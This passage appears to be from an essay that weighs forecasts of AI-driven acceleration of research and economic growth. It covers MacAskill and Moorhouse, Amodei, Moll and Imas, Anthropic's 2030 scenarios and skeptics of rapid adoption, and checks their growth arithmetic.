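
Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year. The paper's conservative scenario assumes that developers can't make training runs any larger and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. By the paper's calculation, that would give more than three centuries of progress.

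Their growth rates could be badly wrong without affecting the conclusion, because the margin is so large. The argument is more vulnerable in assuming that AI will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work of research, and that this work is the main limit on progress.

### The century as a unit

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People would land on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

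Their calculation uses a different century. It consists of total factor productivity growing 1.25% a year for a hundred years:

$$1.0125^{100} \approx 3.5.$$

This 3.5-fold gain would have taken Americans 66 years at Gordon's rate for 1920–1970 and 311 years at his rate for 2004–2014. So "a century of progress" means a certain amount of productivity growth, not any particular hundred years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average, so it doesn't have to include any particular inventions. Medicine could make no progress if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly enough. That is consistent with their unit, but it undermines the thought experiment, because the century after 1925 changed people's lives through penicillin, jet aircraft and better crops as well as computers. A decade of rapid progress in mathematics with no new medicines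 would be very different.

In addition, a technology raises productivity only when people use it. A design for a jet engine adds nothing to output until somebody has built the factories, the aircraft and the runways. The equation has no term for this work, so an idea counts as finished once researchers have found it.

### Waiting for experiments

Researchers also have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, $C$, and physical inputs such as laboratory equipment, $P$:

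$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}.$$

If $P$ stays fixed while thinking increases ten-million-fold, research effort still rises about 79,000-fold. But this formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose instead that it mostly can't:

$$S = \frac{1}{0.7/C + 0.3/P}.$$

With $P$ fixed at 1, research effort cannot rise above 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times its starting level, however many AI researchers there are. Progress would speed up at most 2.5-fold, well short of tenfold. Both formulas start from the same 70% weight on thinking, so we can't use present spending on research to determine which one is right. Jones and Tonetti make the pessimistic assumption about the whole economy, and call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

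MacAskill and Moorhouse argue persuasively that AI researchers could design much better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also argue that physical inputs would grow, because investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and robots. But in a footnote they consider a scenario in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments done one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises growth to about 20% a year, which is above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially as this scenario doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

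Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology and medicine alone in October 2024. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his prediction of a "compressed 21st century", in which AI makes in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He counts those years from when AI is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and developers can run millions of copies of it.

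Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts that slow experiments, missing data, regulation and the laws of physics will limit what intelligence can do. He is still optimistic because he thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing. He argues that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. He also notes that biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it.

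The CRISPR delay looks more avoidable now than it did then, because biologists knew of countless oddities in bacteria and nothing marked this one as special. But a million AI researchers could investigate a great many oddities at once, so hindsight doesn't defeat the example. His numbers are a bigger problem. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, the total speed-up is

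$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5.$$

The work of 50 to 100 years would then take 9 to 18 years. Amodei thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries, which would bring the speedup closer to tenfold, but much of that later progress consists of clinical trials.

His unit is better in one way, since advances in mathematics can't count as a century of progress in medicine. But it is impossible to check, because nobody will observe what biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI.

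### Growth rates and levels

Forecasts of economic growth are easier to check. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite Amodei's claim that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15% a year. They also quote an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas agree that AI's capabilities are exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

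They advise people to start by asking how much richer the country will be in fifteen years, and only then to work out the growth rate:

$$g = \left(\frac{Y_{15}}{Y_0}\right)^{1/15} - 1.$$

An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows 4.7% a year on average. If it grows only 2% a year for the first five years, it has to average 6.1% over the next ten to double on time. An economy that grows tenfold in fifteen years averages 16.6% a year, and another fifteen years at that rate would make it a hundred times its original size.

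This is a good way to catch careless forecasts, since someone who casually predicts 16% growth may not believe the country will become ten times richer. But it tests only growth that lasts, because one year of 15% growth leaves the economy just 15% larger. Surprise at a large number also isn't evidence against it. Few Americans in 1891 would have predicted that income per person would grow about tenfold by 2007, but it did, at Gordon's average rate of 2% a year.

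Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth, and argue that all of them have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

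Second, whatever machines make very cheap tends to shrink as a share of the economy, as printing did in Coyle's example. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, citing farming, which now produces less than 1% of American GDP. They therefore forecast an explosion in physical production, such as factories and robots, but are more cautious about GDP.

MacAskill and Moll have nevertheless bet on GDP. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms they agreed in August 2026. MacAskill wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and three other people joined at the same odds.

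At those odds, MacAskill needs only a 20% chance of such growth to break even, so both bettors could think it unlikely. A loss for him won't refute the century-in-a-decade argument, because AI might match human researchers after 2033. If he wins, Moll's levels argument could still be right about the following decade.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy in 2030. It calculates the share of all tasks that AI affects by multiplying the share AI can help with by the share of that work for which people use it. In the extreme scenario, AI can help with 50% of tasks and people use it for 60% of that work, so it affects 30% of all tasks. The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of that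 work, so it affected 1.4% of all tasks. It doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected | GDP growth | Total factor productivity growth | Growth in the stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.67% |
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.69% |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.76% |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 7.3% | 2.02% |

Total factor productivity grew 1.89% a year in 1920–1970, Gordon's fastest half-century. The modest scenario falls well short of that rate and the substantial one exceeds it, though for one year rather than fifty. Moll and Imas, the sceptics in this debate, suggest a baseline slightly below the substantial scenario. Yet if growth averaged 4 to 5% for fifteen years, American incomes would rise about twice as fast as they did over the twentieth century.

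At 15.4% a year the economy would double every four and a half years. No leading economy has grown that fast, but one of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that poorer countries have often had double-digit growth while catching up. They did it by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. If AI's abilities got far enough ahead of its use, rich countries might be in a similar position, with a lot of working technology still to adopt. The comparison is speculative, but catch-up growth is a better precedent for such rates than anything in American history.

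Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas (last column of the table) grows only slightly faster than it would without AI, because Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks hold research back. Nearly all the extra growth comes from AI taking over existing work. At 7.3% a year, productivity would take about 17 years to complete the century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse define. But the new ideas that would take a century to produce without AI would still take 83 years.

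In this model, growth can reach 15% without explosive research, which is one of the five assumptions, so they don't all have to hold. The small effect on research may be an underestimate. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound because they leave out some ways in which research and automation speed each other up, and Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer thought it too low.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a much more bullish model where growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks. That is about the share in Anthropic's extreme scenario, so the two models give roughly similar results if AI takes over that much work in a few years. The most important question is whether AI will do so. The extreme scenario requires the affected share of tasks to rise 21-fold in three and a half years. By comparison, electric motors took ten years to go from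 under 5% to 25% of the power that drove American factory machinery.

### How quickly people can adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI adoption to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" but still important, like electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, adopting them and reorganizing work around them. Methods can improve in months, but the later stages depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to learn from real use, which takes time. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

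The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives rough numbers for such delays in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, though hype can spread much faster. Software then takes 20 years or more to reach large-scale use, and hardware takes longer. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and robotaxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. He says reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale.

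The last figure overestimates how long the effects take to begin. American productivity growth sped up 37 years after Edison opened his power station and 18 years after the first mass-market PCs. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Rodney Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about all his other examples. No doubt they had, but the reader had a point, because AI has reached American workers much faster than computers did. Much of its use is still occasional, so this shows that people can start using AI quickly but is weaker evidence of how soon they will reorganize around it.

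A better objection to both forecasts is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. An AI agent can rewrite a company's old software, as Sumner's port of Bun showed, or draft its new procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. If a shortage of skilled labour caused most of the delay in past cases, and AI supplies that labour, then adoption will take less time than it did in those cases.

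Some of the delay has other causes, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one of them. If technology moved ten times as fast and people didn't, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They warn that governments would make bad decisions under such pressure. Hospital boards, courts and planning committees would face the same pressure, and would either approve new technology carelessly or delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same comparison to explain why the economy won't move ten times as fast.

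### Forecasting what AI will be able to do

Rodney Brooks also uses history to argue about AI's abilities, with less success. His 2020 post *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected AI to transform the world over decades, as aircraft did. But he compared reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which nobody can do by improving aircraft because it takes rockets, which work on different principles.

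He says that he held the belief first and then found an analogy to fit it. Someone who expected rapid progress could have chosen a different one, such as the early steam engine, which people improved until it could power ships across oceans. The analogy has also looked weaker since 2020. Better aircraft never got noticeably closer to the Moon, whereas neural networks have gone from writing shaky paragraphs to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. They may still lack something that only a new method can supply, but the gap no longer looks like the one between an aeroplane and the Moon.

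Rodney Brooks makes a more careful argument in his more recent *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), which follows steam power well beyond the mine pumps of 1712. Steamships crossed oceans profitably from around 1838, and power stations could generate electricity with the steam turbine, invented in 1884. Around 1900, steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. Petrol engines replaced it in cars, and it was never right for aircraft. Brooks concludes that neural networks may also stop being the best answer to new problems, and that researchers should already be working on their successors.

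This is sensible advice, but it isn't much of a forecast, and he says that nobody knows when it will happen. Steam transformed one industry after another for nearly two hundred years before it was overtaken. A forecaster in 1800 who knew that every technology is eventually overtaken could not have predicted the railways from that.

Forecasters can do better with recent measurements of AI itself than with the history of steam or flight, which is only indirect evidence about AI. Early in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that the length of machine-learning tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. They also estimated that developers could make training runs about 10,000 times larger before power and other limits stopped them. Such trends can break, and past discontinuities show that progress sometimes jumps ahead of the trend.

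The twentieth century is a better guide to AI's economic effects than AI's own record, which covers only a few years. AI's effect on productivity is also still small enough for economists to argue about. The older record covers many technologies in many countries, and the same obstacles recur. Firms have to replace equipment before it has worn out, retrain staff, win over regulators and find customers. A forecaster can start from those delays and shorten them where there is evidence that AI is doing the work. Sumner's port is such evidence for software, but there is very little so far for power lines and clinical trials.
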